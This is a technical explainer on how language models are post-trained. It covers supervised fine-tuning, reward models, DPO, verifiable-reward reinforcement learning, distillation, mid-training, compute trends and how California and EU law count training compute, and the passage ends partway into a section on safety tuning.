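# Post-training of language models: what the term covers beyond supervised fine-tuning

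## The basic methods for training a model after pre-training

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. It works in tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. What it has learned sits in its weights, the billions of numbers that the network multiplies and adds to turn an input into an output. Given some text, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. To write, it picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is therefore a product with one factor per token:

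π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Here π stands for the model with its current weights. Pre-training produces a base model by running the model over a very large body of text, much of it from the web, and adjusting the weights so that the tokens that actually came next become more probable. Post-training covers later changes to the weights meant to make the model useful, safe or skilled at particular tasks. Most post-training methods use a number that measures how well the model is doing, and this number varies by method. They compute how each weight affects the number, then move all the weights a small step in the direction that improves it.

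### What a base model does with a question

A base model continues the text it is given, even when that text is a question. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) gives an example from GPT-3, the company's base model at the time. When prompted to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences, GPT-3 produced similar requests, to explain gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution. InstructGPT, a post-trained version of GPT-3, began to explain that people went to the moon.

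GPT-3 was working as it was trained to. A page that opens with one such request may well be a list of them, so a list is a good prediction. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, said in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that predicting the next word is "very different" from doing the task a user wants. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the InstructGPT paper, gives a similar example. When asked what a list in a piece of code was for, GPT-3 wrote four multiple-choice options, as though the question came from an exam.

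Even before this training, GPT-3 answered the code question about half the time, and it followed instructions better when the prompt included a few well-chosen examples. OpenAI therefore said that its training "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, and noted that the procedure used less than 2% of the compute and data of pre-training. That was in 2022, and post-training compute has grown rapidly since, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

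### Supervised fine-tuning

The most direct remedy is to show the model good responses and train it to reproduce them. A person or a stronger model writes a response y to a prompt x, and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) minimises the negative log-probability of that response:

loss = −log π(y | x) = −[log π(y₁ | x) + log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + …]

Suppose the example response has three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.8. The whole response has probability 0.04, so the loss is 3.22 (using natural logarithms). Raising the middle probability to 0.4 would reduce the loss to 1.83. The lower a token's probability, the more strongly training acts to raise it.

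Supervised fine-tuning applies the pre-training loss to chosen pairs of prompt and response. Because probabilities must sum to one, making the example response more likely makes all the others slightly less likely, but the data doesn't mark which of those were wrong and which were merely different. Errors also compound. In training, the model predicts each token from text an expert wrote, but in use it continues its own text, so one early slip can leave it continuing a text unlike any it was trained on. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces this problem to older work on imitation.

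The loss is also only a rough guide to quality. Ouyang and colleagues found that their SFT models began to overfit after one pass through the data, meaning that the loss on held-out examples got worse. They trained for 16 passes anyway, because human ratings kept improving.

### Reward models and the drift penalty

People often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one. Preference learning uses these judgments. Its older form has two stages.

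The first stage trains a reward model: a language model whose last layer has been swapped for one that outputs a single number, r(x, y), as a score for response y. Labelers compare responses to the same prompt. Writing y⁺ for the response they prefer and y⁻ for the other, training minimises

loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, which here is the predicted chance that a labeler prefers y⁺. A gap of 0 between the scores gives a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The prediction depends only on the gap, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary.

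In the second stage the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes a response more probable if its score beat expectations and less probable if it fell short. The quantity to maximise is

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π₀ is the model as it stood at the start of this stage, usually the SFT model. The second term is the drift penalty, also called the KL penalty after the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is the average, over responses the model now writes, of log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]. While the two models agree it is zero. A response that has become a hundred times as probable as it was at the start contributes 4.6, multiplied by β.

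*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for penalizing the model as it moves away from its starting point. The reward model is accurate only for responses similar to those it was trained on, so a model that moves too far can get high scores that no longer reflect the quality of its responses. Without the penalty, the model may also end up giving only a few high-scoring answers. A larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point, which leaves it less freedom to increase its reward.

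### InstructGPT, the three-step recipe

InstructGPT put these pieces together in an order that became standard for several years. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and proceeded as follows:

1. SFT on responses that the contractors wrote, for 12,725 training prompts.
2. A reward model, trained on the contractors' rankings of responses to 33,207 prompts. Each ranking covered four to nine responses, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt.
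3. Reinforcement learning against the reward model on 31,144 customer prompts, with no human labels at all.

These datasets are tiny compared with a pre-training corpus, and training on them took little compute. SFT of the largest model used 4.9 petaflop/s-days and its reinforcement learning used 60, compared with 3,640 for pre-training GPT-3. Yet labelers preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the 175-billion-weight GPT-3. When the two models were the same size, labelers preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time.

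The human preference data was noisy. Labelers agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, and reward models tested on labelers whose data they had not been trained on predicted their preferences about 70% of the time. Reinforcement learning also made the model worse at some standard language tasks, including translation and reading comprehension. Mixing pre-training text back into the updates recovered most of the lost performance and worked better than raising the KL penalty coefficient, β.

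Later recipes have more stages and reorder them, but they still draw on the same parts.

### Direct preference optimization

Running the second and third steps means keeping several networks in play and generating text throughout. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the same preference data can train the language model directly. Their argument begins from a known result. For a given reward r, the model that best trades reward against drift is

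π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. Z is hopeless to compute, since it runs over every possible response. But the equation can be turned round to express the reward in terms of the model:

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The reward-model loss uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference Z(x) cancels. What remains is the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO):

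loss = −log σ(β log[π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)] − β log[π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)])

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a separate reward model. Each step raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, and steps are larger for pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model could degenerate.

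DPO is attractive largely because it takes less compute. *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly documented post-training recipe, reports that DPO took about 4 hours on one machine, while reinforcement learning against a reward model took 28 hours on two. Average scores were close, slightly in DPO's favour. The reinforcement learning had received little tuning, so the comparison is better evidence about compute than about the quality either method can reach. DPO also usually trains on a fixed set of preference pairs, which become less representative of the model's outputs as the model changes.

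### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

For some tasks nobody needs to guess what a labeler would prefer. A maths problem may have a known answer, and a test suite can run a program. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name that *Tulu 3* introduced, replaces the reward model with such a check and otherwise keeps the objective above:

average of v(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀), where v = α if the response passes and 0 if it fails

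*Tulu 3* set α to 10 and used 29,946 prompts. About 7,500 were grade-school maths problems from GSM8K, and about 7,500 were competition-level problems from MATH. The rest were instructions with constraints that a program can verify. The score of its model with 8 billion weights rose from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K and from 42.0% to 43.7% on MATH. More recent work often sets α to 1, as *DéjàQ* (2026), a paper on generating training problems, does in its definition.

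A pass or a failure means little until one knows how often the model passes. The older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains an extra network, typically about as large as the model itself, to predict the expected score. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which does without that network. The model attempts the same prompt several times, and each attempt gets an advantage according to how it compares with the rest of its group:

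advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

*DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 attempts per question and scored them with a learned reward model. GRPO is now commonly used with automatic checks, in groups of 8 or 16 attempts.

If a model makes 16 attempts at one problem and 4 pass, with rewards of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the mean reward is 4/16 = 0.25. When k of G attempts pass, the standard deviation of these rewards is √(k(G − k))/G, which here is √(4 × 12)/16 = 0.433. Each passing attempt gets a normalised reward of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. Before rounding, the 16 values sum to zero. Training then raises the probability of every token in the passing attempts and lowers that of every token in the failures. This assigns credit crudely, because it reinforces a wrong turn that the model later corrected in a passing attempt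 and penalises a sound first step in a failed one.

Training multiplies each advantage by the ratio of a token's new probability to its probability when the model generated it. GRPO, like PPO, clips that ratio to a narrow band around 1, which removes the incentive to change the token's probability too much based on one batch.

If only one attempt had passed, it would have received +3.87 and each failure −0.26. If all 16 had passed or all had failed, every reward would have equalled the mean and the model would have learned nothing from the group. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, calculate how often this happens. If the model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that all G attempts pass or all fail is pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ. With 16 attempts, that is about 1% for a problem the model solves a quarter of the time, but 44% for one it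 solves a twentieth of the time. Hard problems therefore waste a lot of computation, and the model can't learn from a problem it never solves using this method.

The drift penalty has become optional here. *AgentMath* (2025), which trains models to solve maths problems with tools, omits it to encourage exploration, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) also omits it. One of the original reasons for the penalty is weaker in this setting, because drift does not make checking a final answer less accurate. Drift may still do harm, however. In the *Tulu 3* experiments, lowering β generally reduced the average score over all evaluations, even while the model kept improving on the task it was being trained on.

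### Distillation

In distillation, one model, the student, learns from the output probabilities of another, the teacher. At each position in a text, both models compute probabilities for the next token, and training shrinks the gap between them:

loss = sum over positions of KL(teacher's probabilities ‖ student's probabilities)

Suppose at some position the teacher gives "large" 0.7, "big" 0.2 and "huge" 0.1, while the student gives them 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The loss at that position is 0.18, and it reaches zero only when all three probabilities match. SFT on a text containing "large" would push the probability of "large" towards 1 and treat "big" as being as wrong as a nonsense word. So a teacher's probabilities carry more information per token than its text does. Practitioners use "distillation" loosely, though, and often mean plain SFT on responses that a teacher wrote.

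Distillation was usually used to make a small model behave like a large one. Tie (2025) describes in *Large Language Models Post-training* how DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, served as a source of reasoning patterns for smaller models. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Large Language Model Post-Training* that distillation is often better seen as a way to preserve behaviour and transfer it between stages of training. Some current recipes use it to combine several specialised teacher models into one student model.

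### Whose text, and which direction

These methods are easier to classify by two distinctions than by their names: who wrote the text the model trains on, and whether the training signal can make a response less likely as well as more likely.

| Method | Who writes the text | Source of the signal | Can it push a response down? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | A person or another model | The example itself | Not by design |
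| DPO | Usually the starting model, in advance | A choice between two responses | Yes, relative to the preferred one |
| Reinforcement learning with a reward model | The model being trained | A learned score | Yes |
| RLVR | The model being trained | An automatic check | Yes |
| Distillation | The teacher, a dataset or the student | The teacher's probabilities | Yes, token by token |

Zhao and colleagues call training on someone else's text off-policy and training on the model's own text on-policy. Off-policy text can contain solutions that the model would almost never produce, which a group of 16 failed attempts lacks. On-policy text contains the model's own mistakes, which are mostly absent from an expert's demonstrations. This is a good reason to begin with SFT and continue with reinforcement learning, even if SFT can be written mathematically as a special case of reinforcement learning,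 as Jiang and colleagues argue.

*DeepSeekMath* tested both distinctions on a model with 1.3 billion weights. One version trained on correct answers that the SFT model had written beforehand, and another trained on correct answers that it wrote itself during training. They performed similarly at first, but the second later did clearly better. GRPO, which also penalises bad answers, did better still. However, GRPO also graded its answers with a reward model, while the other methods treated all correct answers alike, so the gain cannot be credited to the penalties alone.

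A further test compared a model with 7 billion weights after SFT with the same model after subsequent reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning improved the results when the majority answer among many attempts counted, but not when a single correct attempt was enough. It had apparently made correct answers more frequent without enabling the model to solve new problems. DeepSeek's researchers suspected that this was partly because all the reinforcement learning questions came from the SFT data.

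## What the word "post-training" covers and where it stops

"Post-training" has become the collective name for the methods described so far, which all start from a model that can already predict text. What else the term covers is less settled. Developers categorize the same kind of training differently, and in 2019 the term could still mean a different step.

### Where the term comes from

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *BERT Post-Training for Review Reading Comprehension and Aspect-based Sentiment Analysis*, used "post-training" for a step before fine-tuning. They wanted BERT, an early Google language model, to answer shoppers' questions from product reviews, but they had few labelled examples, so they first trained it further on other data. BERT had originally been trained to predict hidden words, largely in Wikipedia articles. They repeated this training on unlabelled reviews, which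 shifted its predictions toward the words reviewers use. In "The ___ is bright", for example, the missing word is likely to be "sun" in Wikipedia but "screen" in a laptop review. They also trained BERT to find answers in passages using SQuAD, a set of more than 100,000 reading-comprehension questions. They then fine-tuned it on questions about reviews.

The training on unlabelled reviews was called post-training, but today it would count as continued pre-training or mid-training. The term would now cover the fine-tuning that followed.

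In a November talk, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026) says that the term originated at OpenAI and became prominent with the release of GPT-4. The abstract of OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) attributes better factuality and behaviour to a "post-training alignment process", and the list of contributors includes a group called "Deployment & post-training", so the term was evidently in everyday use at the company. Lambert's account dates the word itself at least four years too late, since Xu and colleagues had already used it in a title. His account is plausible for the current sense of the term, though the GPT-4 report doesn't establish who coined it.

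In the GPT-4 Technical Report, "post-training" mostly means reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind InstructGPT. OpenAI thought of it as shaping behaviour more than adding ability. On multiple-choice exam questions, GPT-4 did equally well on average before and after RLHF. The base model's confidence in an answer generally matched its chance of being right, but post-training weakened that match considerably. Developers now also rely on post-training to add ability, so the report's phrase "alignment process" no longer describes it well.

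### Defining it by time, by aim or by method

Feuer (2026), in *Post-Training in the Open*, defines post-training by when it happens, as "everything we do to a model after" its initial training on the pre-training corpus. Feuer was describing Snowball, a model from the open-development project Marin. Lambert first gives its aim, to make base models more useful for later tasks, and then names three methods: SFT, preference learning and RLVR. Ivison, in *Language Model Post-Training*, slides for a University of Washington course, calls it "a bag of techniques for adapting" and draws SFT, reinforcement learning and merging as parts of a loop that developers may repeat several times.

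For InstructGPT these definitions all give the same answer. They come apart on less ordinary cases.

To make Nemotron 3.5 Super, a model with 120 billion weights, NVIDIA started from an earlier base model and distilled a larger base model into it over 1 trillion tokens. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes this work under "Pretraining". That seems right, since the result was still a base model and nothing in this step was meant to turn a text predictor into an assistant. Read literally, though, a definition by time would make it post-training, because the original pre-training was long over. So would any list of methods that includes distillation.

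Merging, which combines the weights of several tuned models by arithmetic, happens after pre-training and has the same aims as the other methods. It is not one of Lambert's three methods, but it appears in Ivison's drawing. Whether merging counts as training is a separate question from whether it belongs to post-training.

Writing a better prompt can make a model more useful after pre-training, but most people don't count it as post-training because the weights stay the same. Some use the term more broadly. In a comparison of earlier surveys, Zhao and colleagues list one on post-training that covers test-time compute, which means letting a finished model think for longer or try more often.

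Even reinforcement learning, an obvious entry on a list of post-training methods, may not be exclusive to post-training. *Reinforcement Mid-Training* (2025) proposes using it on large amounts of unlabelled text before post-training begins, although cost has been the main obstacle so far. Such lists also become outdated, as one written in 2023 would not have included RLVR.

A workable definition therefore needs conditions on the model's weights and on the timing and purpose of the training. The weights condition excludes prompting, and the purpose condition excludes distilling one base model into another. The definition includes NVIDIA's first SFT stage, which taught a text-only model to interpret images, even though that is a larger change than the word "tuning" suggests. Mid-training remains a borderline case.

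### What the model learns and how its weights change

Much confusion comes from mixing names for training goals with names for training methods. "Safety tuning" and "tool-use training" describe what a developer wants the model to learn, while "SFT", "RLVR" and "merging" describe how the weights change. Both kinds of name can apply to the same training, as when a developer uses SFT for safety tuning.

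Almost any aim can be combined with almost any method. The grid below gives a possible training signal for each combination.

| Aim | SFT: an example to copy | Preference learning: a choice between responses | RLVR: an automatic check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | A request with a good response | The response that better does what the user asked | A program counts words or looks for a required phrase |
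| Safety | A refusal of a harmful request, or a full answer to a harmless one | A safe and helpful answer over a harmful or evasive one | Rarely available, so a model often grades against written rules |
| Tool use | A record of a task done with the right calls | The more sensible of two attempts | The task ended in the required state |
| Reasoning | A worked solution | The sounder of two solutions | The final answer is correct, or the code passes its tests |
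| Factuality | A correct answer, or an admission of not knowing | A true answer over a popular myth | The answer matches a reference |
| Formatting | A response in the required layout | The better laid-out response | A parser accepts the output |
| Persona | A conversation in the intended character | The reply closer to that character | No obvious check |

Distillation and merging have no columns because they can be used for every row. Both transfer whatever the teacher or the merged models have learned.

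The right-hand column is weakest where quality is a matter of judgment. For GPT-4, OpenAI worked around this by having GPT-4 itself sort responses according to a written rubric, for instance into refusals in the desired style and evasive ones, and using the result as an extra reward. Persona is even harder to check. *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models* (Lambert, 2026) lists character training among badly underexplored research questions.

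A stage rarely has one aim. NVIDIA's first SFT stage mixed data for vision, reasoning, chat, long documents, safety and agents (models that carry out a task over many steps, usually with tools). The same aim can also span several stages. To teach tool use, NVIDIA added to its SFT data 14,169 recorded attempts at answering questions about video. It later used reinforcement learning on financial tasks that required searching company filings, and trained a separate copy of the model on visual tools.

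Training that helps with one aim can also harm a similar-sounding one. GPT-4's base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, a test whose wrong answers are common misconceptions. After RLHF it was much better, and its answers no longer endorsed the saying that you can't teach an old dog new tricks. But the same training made its confidence a poorer guide to whether it was right.

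### Terms that overlap with post-training

"Fine-tuning" is an older and looser term than "post-training". Xu and colleagues used it to mean adding one layer to a network and training it on labelled examples of a single task. OpenAI wrote that it fine-tuned GPT-4 with RLHF, which treats reinforcement learning as a kind of fine-tuning. California's law on frontier models instead lists the two side by side. Companies also use the word for adapting a finished model to their own documents, and that model has often been through its developer's whole post-training process. "SFT" is the safer term for supervised fine-tuning when the method matters.

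Alignment is an aim, and Ivison applies the word to the part of post-training that gives a model values. Teaching a model to win programming contests is post-training, but few people would call it alignment. NVIDIA treats alignment as one speciality among several, and trained separate models for alignment, video reasoning and visual tool use.

Continued pre-training keeps the pre-training objective and changes the text. NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3.5 Super on another 100 billion tokens, a tenth from text in Indian languages and the rest following the earlier mixture. Scores on five benchmarks in those languages rose by 5 to 10 percentage points, and NVIDIA found no loss on its English tests. This training added to the model's knowledge but did not bring it closer to being an assistant.

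In "post-training quantization", "post-training" means only that the quantization happens after training. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, so that the model needs less memory and runs faster. It changes the weights but aims to preserve what the model can do. NVIDIA's four-bit version of Nemotron 3.5 Super kept a median of 99.62% of the 16-bit version's accuracy across 36 benchmarks, with 2.43 times the throughput on an agent workload. The boundary between quantization and post-training isn't strict, because NVIDIA also trained the model with a form of distillation to make up for the lost precision.

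The most misleading neighbour is "post-training enhancements". Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, use it for any technique that improves a system after its initial training. They sort these techniques into five types:

- tool use
- prompting methods
- scaffolding, which is software that organises a model's work, for example by splitting up a task and calling the model repeatedly
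- solution selection, which means generating several answers and choosing one
- data generation

Some of these enhancements, such as fine-tuning a model to use a web browser, change the weights and are also ordinary post-training. Prompting and scaffolding do not change the weights.

To compare such different techniques, Davidson and colleagues estimated how much additional training compute would have produced the same improvement as each one. For most of the techniques they surveyed, it was more than five times the original amount, and for some it was more than twenty times. These figures are rough because they are based on existing results, not new experiments. Current systems also show such gains. For example, NVIDIA raised Nemotron 3.5 Super's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work at a computer's command line, from 62.7% to 71.9% without changing any weights, by running several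 agents in parallel and having the model verify the results.

Lawmakers have used a similar phrase even more broadly. According to a California State Assembly analysis, one bill defined "post-training modification" as changing a model's capabilities by any means. Its examples include fine-tuning, removing safeguards, providing tools or data, and building the model into other software. Under that definition, connecting a model to a search engine would count, even if the model itself were unchanged.

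### Mid-training, the hardest case

Mid-training has no agreed definition. *OctoThinker* (2025), a paper on how mid-training affects later reinforcement learning, repeats a report that the term first appeared in an OpenAI job description in mid-2024. The paper defines mid-training by quantity, as a stage that needs more data and compute than post-training but less than pre-training. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses both position and quantity, and notes that the data often includes text formatted as instructions. Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training*, put more emphasis on its purpose, which is to improve chosen abilities such as mathematics, coding and the handling of long texts while preserving general competence. Mo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Mid-Training of Large Language Models*, focus on the training schedule.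 They describe a series of phases that use better data and longer inputs and resemble annealing, which means making smaller updates to the model towards the end of a run.

None of these criteria settles where mid-training ends. Position helps only if we already know where post-training begins, and quantities vary greatly between models.

Nemotron 3.5 Super had a mid-training stage of 65.4 billion tokens on software engineering. NVIDIA explains that pre-training runs on short passages, so whole code repositories and project histories are often too long for it, and that it includes almost no records of agents at work. SFT could cover this material, but SFT data is mostly synthetic, and a very long SFT stage can reduce what a model later gains from reinforcement learning.

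Reports of software problems, paired with the code changes that fixed them, made up 41% of the tokens, and whole repositories another 20%. Edit histories and build logs supplied 4%. Another 25% repeated earlier data, with 20% from pre-training and 5% from the stage that had taught the model to handle long inputs. The last 10% was trajectories, which are full records of an agent's attempts at tasks, including its tool calls and their results. The model received the tools' responses as input, but NVIDIA computed the loss only on the text that the agent had written. NVIDIA also raised the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, to about twice its final value in pre-training and then held it constant, whereas annealing lowers it.

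NVIDIA measured the effect of mid-training by giving the same SFT, on about 33 billion tokens, to two checkpoints (saved copies of the weights), one with mid-training and one without. It then tested both in several harnesses, which are the software that connects a model to its tools. Each harness has its own instructions and tool-call formats. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved on the first attempt.

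| Test | Harness | SFT only | Mid-training, then SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | OpenHands | 71.3 | 71.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Hermes | 59.8 | 63.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Pi | 57.4 | 67.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified | OpenCode | 54.4 | 65.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Claude Code | 53.8 | 58.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Codex | 48.4 | 61.8 |

In OpenHands, which NVIDIA uses for its standard evaluations, the difference was within the normal variation between runs, about one point. Scores on two related tests in the same harness did not change either. In the other five harnesses, mid-training raised the score by 8.6 points on average, and by 6.8 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1. On DeepSWE, NVIDIA's hardest test of long software tasks, the score rose from 6.4% to 10.4%. A developer who tested only SWE-bench Verified in OpenHands would have concluded that mid-training did not help.

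Because the SFT was identical, mid-training must account for the difference, but it is less clear which part of mid-training was responsible. This comparison does not separate the effect of the trajectories from that of the other 90% of the data, although the obvious explanation for better results in unfamiliar harnesses is that the trajectories came from many different ones. It also doesn't include a model trained on 65.4 billion tokens of different data. The SFT used an experimental mixture, not the one behind the released model, although NVIDIA has found that the experimental mixture reliably predicts results after full post-training.

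Mid-training lowered the model's score on RULER-1M from 79.9 to 33.5. RULER-1M tests whether a model can use information spread over a million tokens, and the score fell because mid-training used inputs of at most 256,000 tokens. Training on a further 9 billion tokens of longer inputs raised the score to 81.0.

NVIDIA describes all of this under "Pretraining" and says that it leaves the shaping of behaviour to post-training. That is a fair description of nine tenths of the data. The remaining tenth is about 6.5 billion tokens of agent trajectories, and training on the agent's own text in them is effectively SFT. NVIDIA calls these trajectories the only "SFT-style data" in the mixture. The boundary is also unclear in DeepSeek-R1's post-training, where Lambert labels an early stage "SFT/mid-training".

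It therefore makes sense to treat mid-training as a separate stage and describe what it contained. A base model from 2026 may already have seen thousands of worked examples of tool use, whereas GPT-3 had not. Comparing such a model before and after post-training will understate how much of its behaviour came from deliberate teaching.

### Recipes and compute from 2022 to 2026

Lambert's talk divides the period by a few influential models, and Lambert's textbook gives the details.

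| Period | Example | Main steps after pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| 2022–2023 | InstructGPT | SFT, a reward model, reinforcement learning |
| 2024 | Tulu 3 | SFT on about a million examples, preference learning, a short RLVR stage |
| 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | SFT on over 100,000 reasoning samples, large-scale RLVR, SFT on about 800,000 samples selected mostly from the model's own output, a final round of reinforcement learning |
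| 2026 | MiMo-V2-Flash | Shared SFT, separate specialist models trained with SFT and reinforcement learning, distillation of the specialists into one model |

DeepSeek drew the first set of reasoning samples from R1-Zero, an experimental model trained with reinforcement learning directly after pre-training. In Lambert's view, recipes changed more in the past year than in the three years before it. Earlier recipes had come to put a single model through many rounds of training, while those of 2026 combine specialist models that developers train separately, though laboratories are far from unanimous about this.

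A model's actual post-training history is more complicated than any row of the table. Feuer's team at Marin produced more than 100 post-trained versions of Snowball. The released version descends from a family tree of 14 models, connected by SFT, RLVR, merging and a less common form of preference learning. Each generation was better overall, but most of the checkpoints got worse on at least one benchmark. By contrast, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, the smaller sibling of Nemotron 3.5 Super, had no mid-training, one SFT stage and one RLVR stage. Calling both Nemotron models "post-trained" leaves out most of what distinguishes them.

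Spending on post-training has changed along with the recipes. Davidson and colleagues wrote in 2023 that fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* reported in June 2025 that laboratories were still spending little on reinforcement learning compared with pre-training. Lambert's November talk shows a later SemiAnalysis estimate for the combined compute of Anthropic and OpenAI. Between the first quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2026, pre-training's share falls from 67% to 7%, while the share for post-training and reinforcement learning rises from 5% to 55%.

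These are outside estimates, and for the later quarters they are partly projections. They are shares of a growing total, so if the two companies' compute grew about tenfold over the period, they would be using as much compute for pre-training as before. The figures don't describe any single model, since a company's compute also goes to experiments and to models it never releases.

Still, the trend is consistent with other evidence. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on one base model, GPT-4o, and for 18 months its progress came from post-training alone. But Anthropic, xAI and especially Google continued to gain a good deal from larger pre-training runs.

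Much of the expense comes from long tasks, because reinforcement learning has to wait for the model to finish its attempts. Lambert cites Microsoft AI's data on a million attempts from one day of training. The median attempt at an instruction-following problem took 2 minutes and a single turn, while the median software-engineering attempt took 93 minutes and 249 turns. When there is no automatic check, other models have to grade the results, which adds to the expense.

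Expanding post-training takes more than compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* notes that it also takes many experiments, especially on larger and newer models, and high-quality data that developers need time to design and collect. Epoch AI sees this as one reason OpenAI, under pressure from competitors, chose to post-train a smaller model instead of GPT-4.5.

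### How California and the EU count the compute

Some laws, including those in California and the European Union, impose duties on developers according to how much compute went into a model. Both jurisdictions count compute used in post-training as well as pre-training. If they counted only pre-training, a company could now do most of its work on a model without that work counting toward the total.

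California's SB 53 applies to "frontier models", which are general models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) counts the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer. A model with 7 × 10²⁵ operations of pre-training and 4 × 10²⁵ of reinforcement learning would therefore qualify, although neither stage reaches the threshold alone. The definition does not specify which supporting computations count.

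The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations. The model's provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, and assess and reduce the risks. The Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat everything a provider does to a model after the main pre-training run starts as part of that model's lifecycle. Under the guidelines, providers should generally count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities.

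Under the guidelines, if a developer generates 100 synthetic samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts, unless the data is public. Evaluations, failed experiments and the training of reward models do not count. The annex does not mention the attempts a model generates during reinforcement learning. The general rule and the rule on synthetic data both suggest that these attempts count too, including the failures. For long agent tasks, they could account for most of the total compute.

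The compute used to train specialist models counts towards the final model if the developer merges their weights, but need not count if the developer distils them into a student, even when the teachers are versions of the same model. Suppose that pre-training took 8 × 10²⁴ operations and each of four specialists took another 10²⁴. Merging them gives a total of 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold. Distilling them into a fresh copy of the base model, using another 10²⁴ operations, gives a counted total of 9 × 10²⁴, which is under the threshold even though the distilled model took slightly more compute to make than the merged one.

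## Safety tuning

Safety tuning is post-training meant to make a model decline or safely handle harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, since a model that refused everything would be useless. Developers usually combine SFT, preference learning and reinforcement learning to do this. A model that uses tools must also resist instructions hidden in tool results.

Safety tuning changes the weights of the model that answers the user. A guard model is a separate model that classifies prompts or answers, typically as safe, unsafe or controversial, so that other software can block the unsafe ones without changing the answering model. *JT-Safe* (Feng, Meng and colleagues, 2025) mentions several guard models, including Llama Guard and WildGuard. Developers also use guard models during safety tuning, to check training data and grade answers.

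Developers can also remove harmful text from the data before pre-training. Feng and colleagues at China Mobile filter pornography, illegal content and other material out of their corpus, and attach safety labels to documents. They argue that unsafe answers come mainly from pre-training, and that safeguards added later cannot fully prevent them. But they accept that nobody can remove every error and bias from so large a corpus. Some harmful text presumably remains too, so post-training still has to address its effects.

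### Refusal examples in the SFT data

The simplest method adds harmful requests to the SFT data, each paired with a refusal for the model to imitate. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues tested it in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023), when many open models had learned to follow instructions from data with few refusals. They took 2,000 questions from a collection of attempts to provoke harmful answers, used GPT-3.5 to turn each into an instruction and write a safe response, and reviewed the responses by hand. One prompt asks for a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house. The target response apologises, says the model cannot provide information that goes against the law, and offers help with something legal.

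Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write the objective for this kind of training as a weighted sum:

loss = α × (loss on refusals of harmful requests) + (1 − α) × (loss on answers to harmless requests)

Both terms are the ordinary SFT loss. A value of α near 1 puts nearly all the weight on refusing, and a value near 0 puts it on answering.

Bianchi and colleagues added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 ordinary instructions. Without safety examples, LLaMA 7B gave unsafe responses to 44 of the first 50 malicious instructions they checked by hand. Harmfulness began to fall with only 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 reduced it substantially. General ability hardly changed. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the model scored 77.2% with no safety examples and 77.1% with 2,000.

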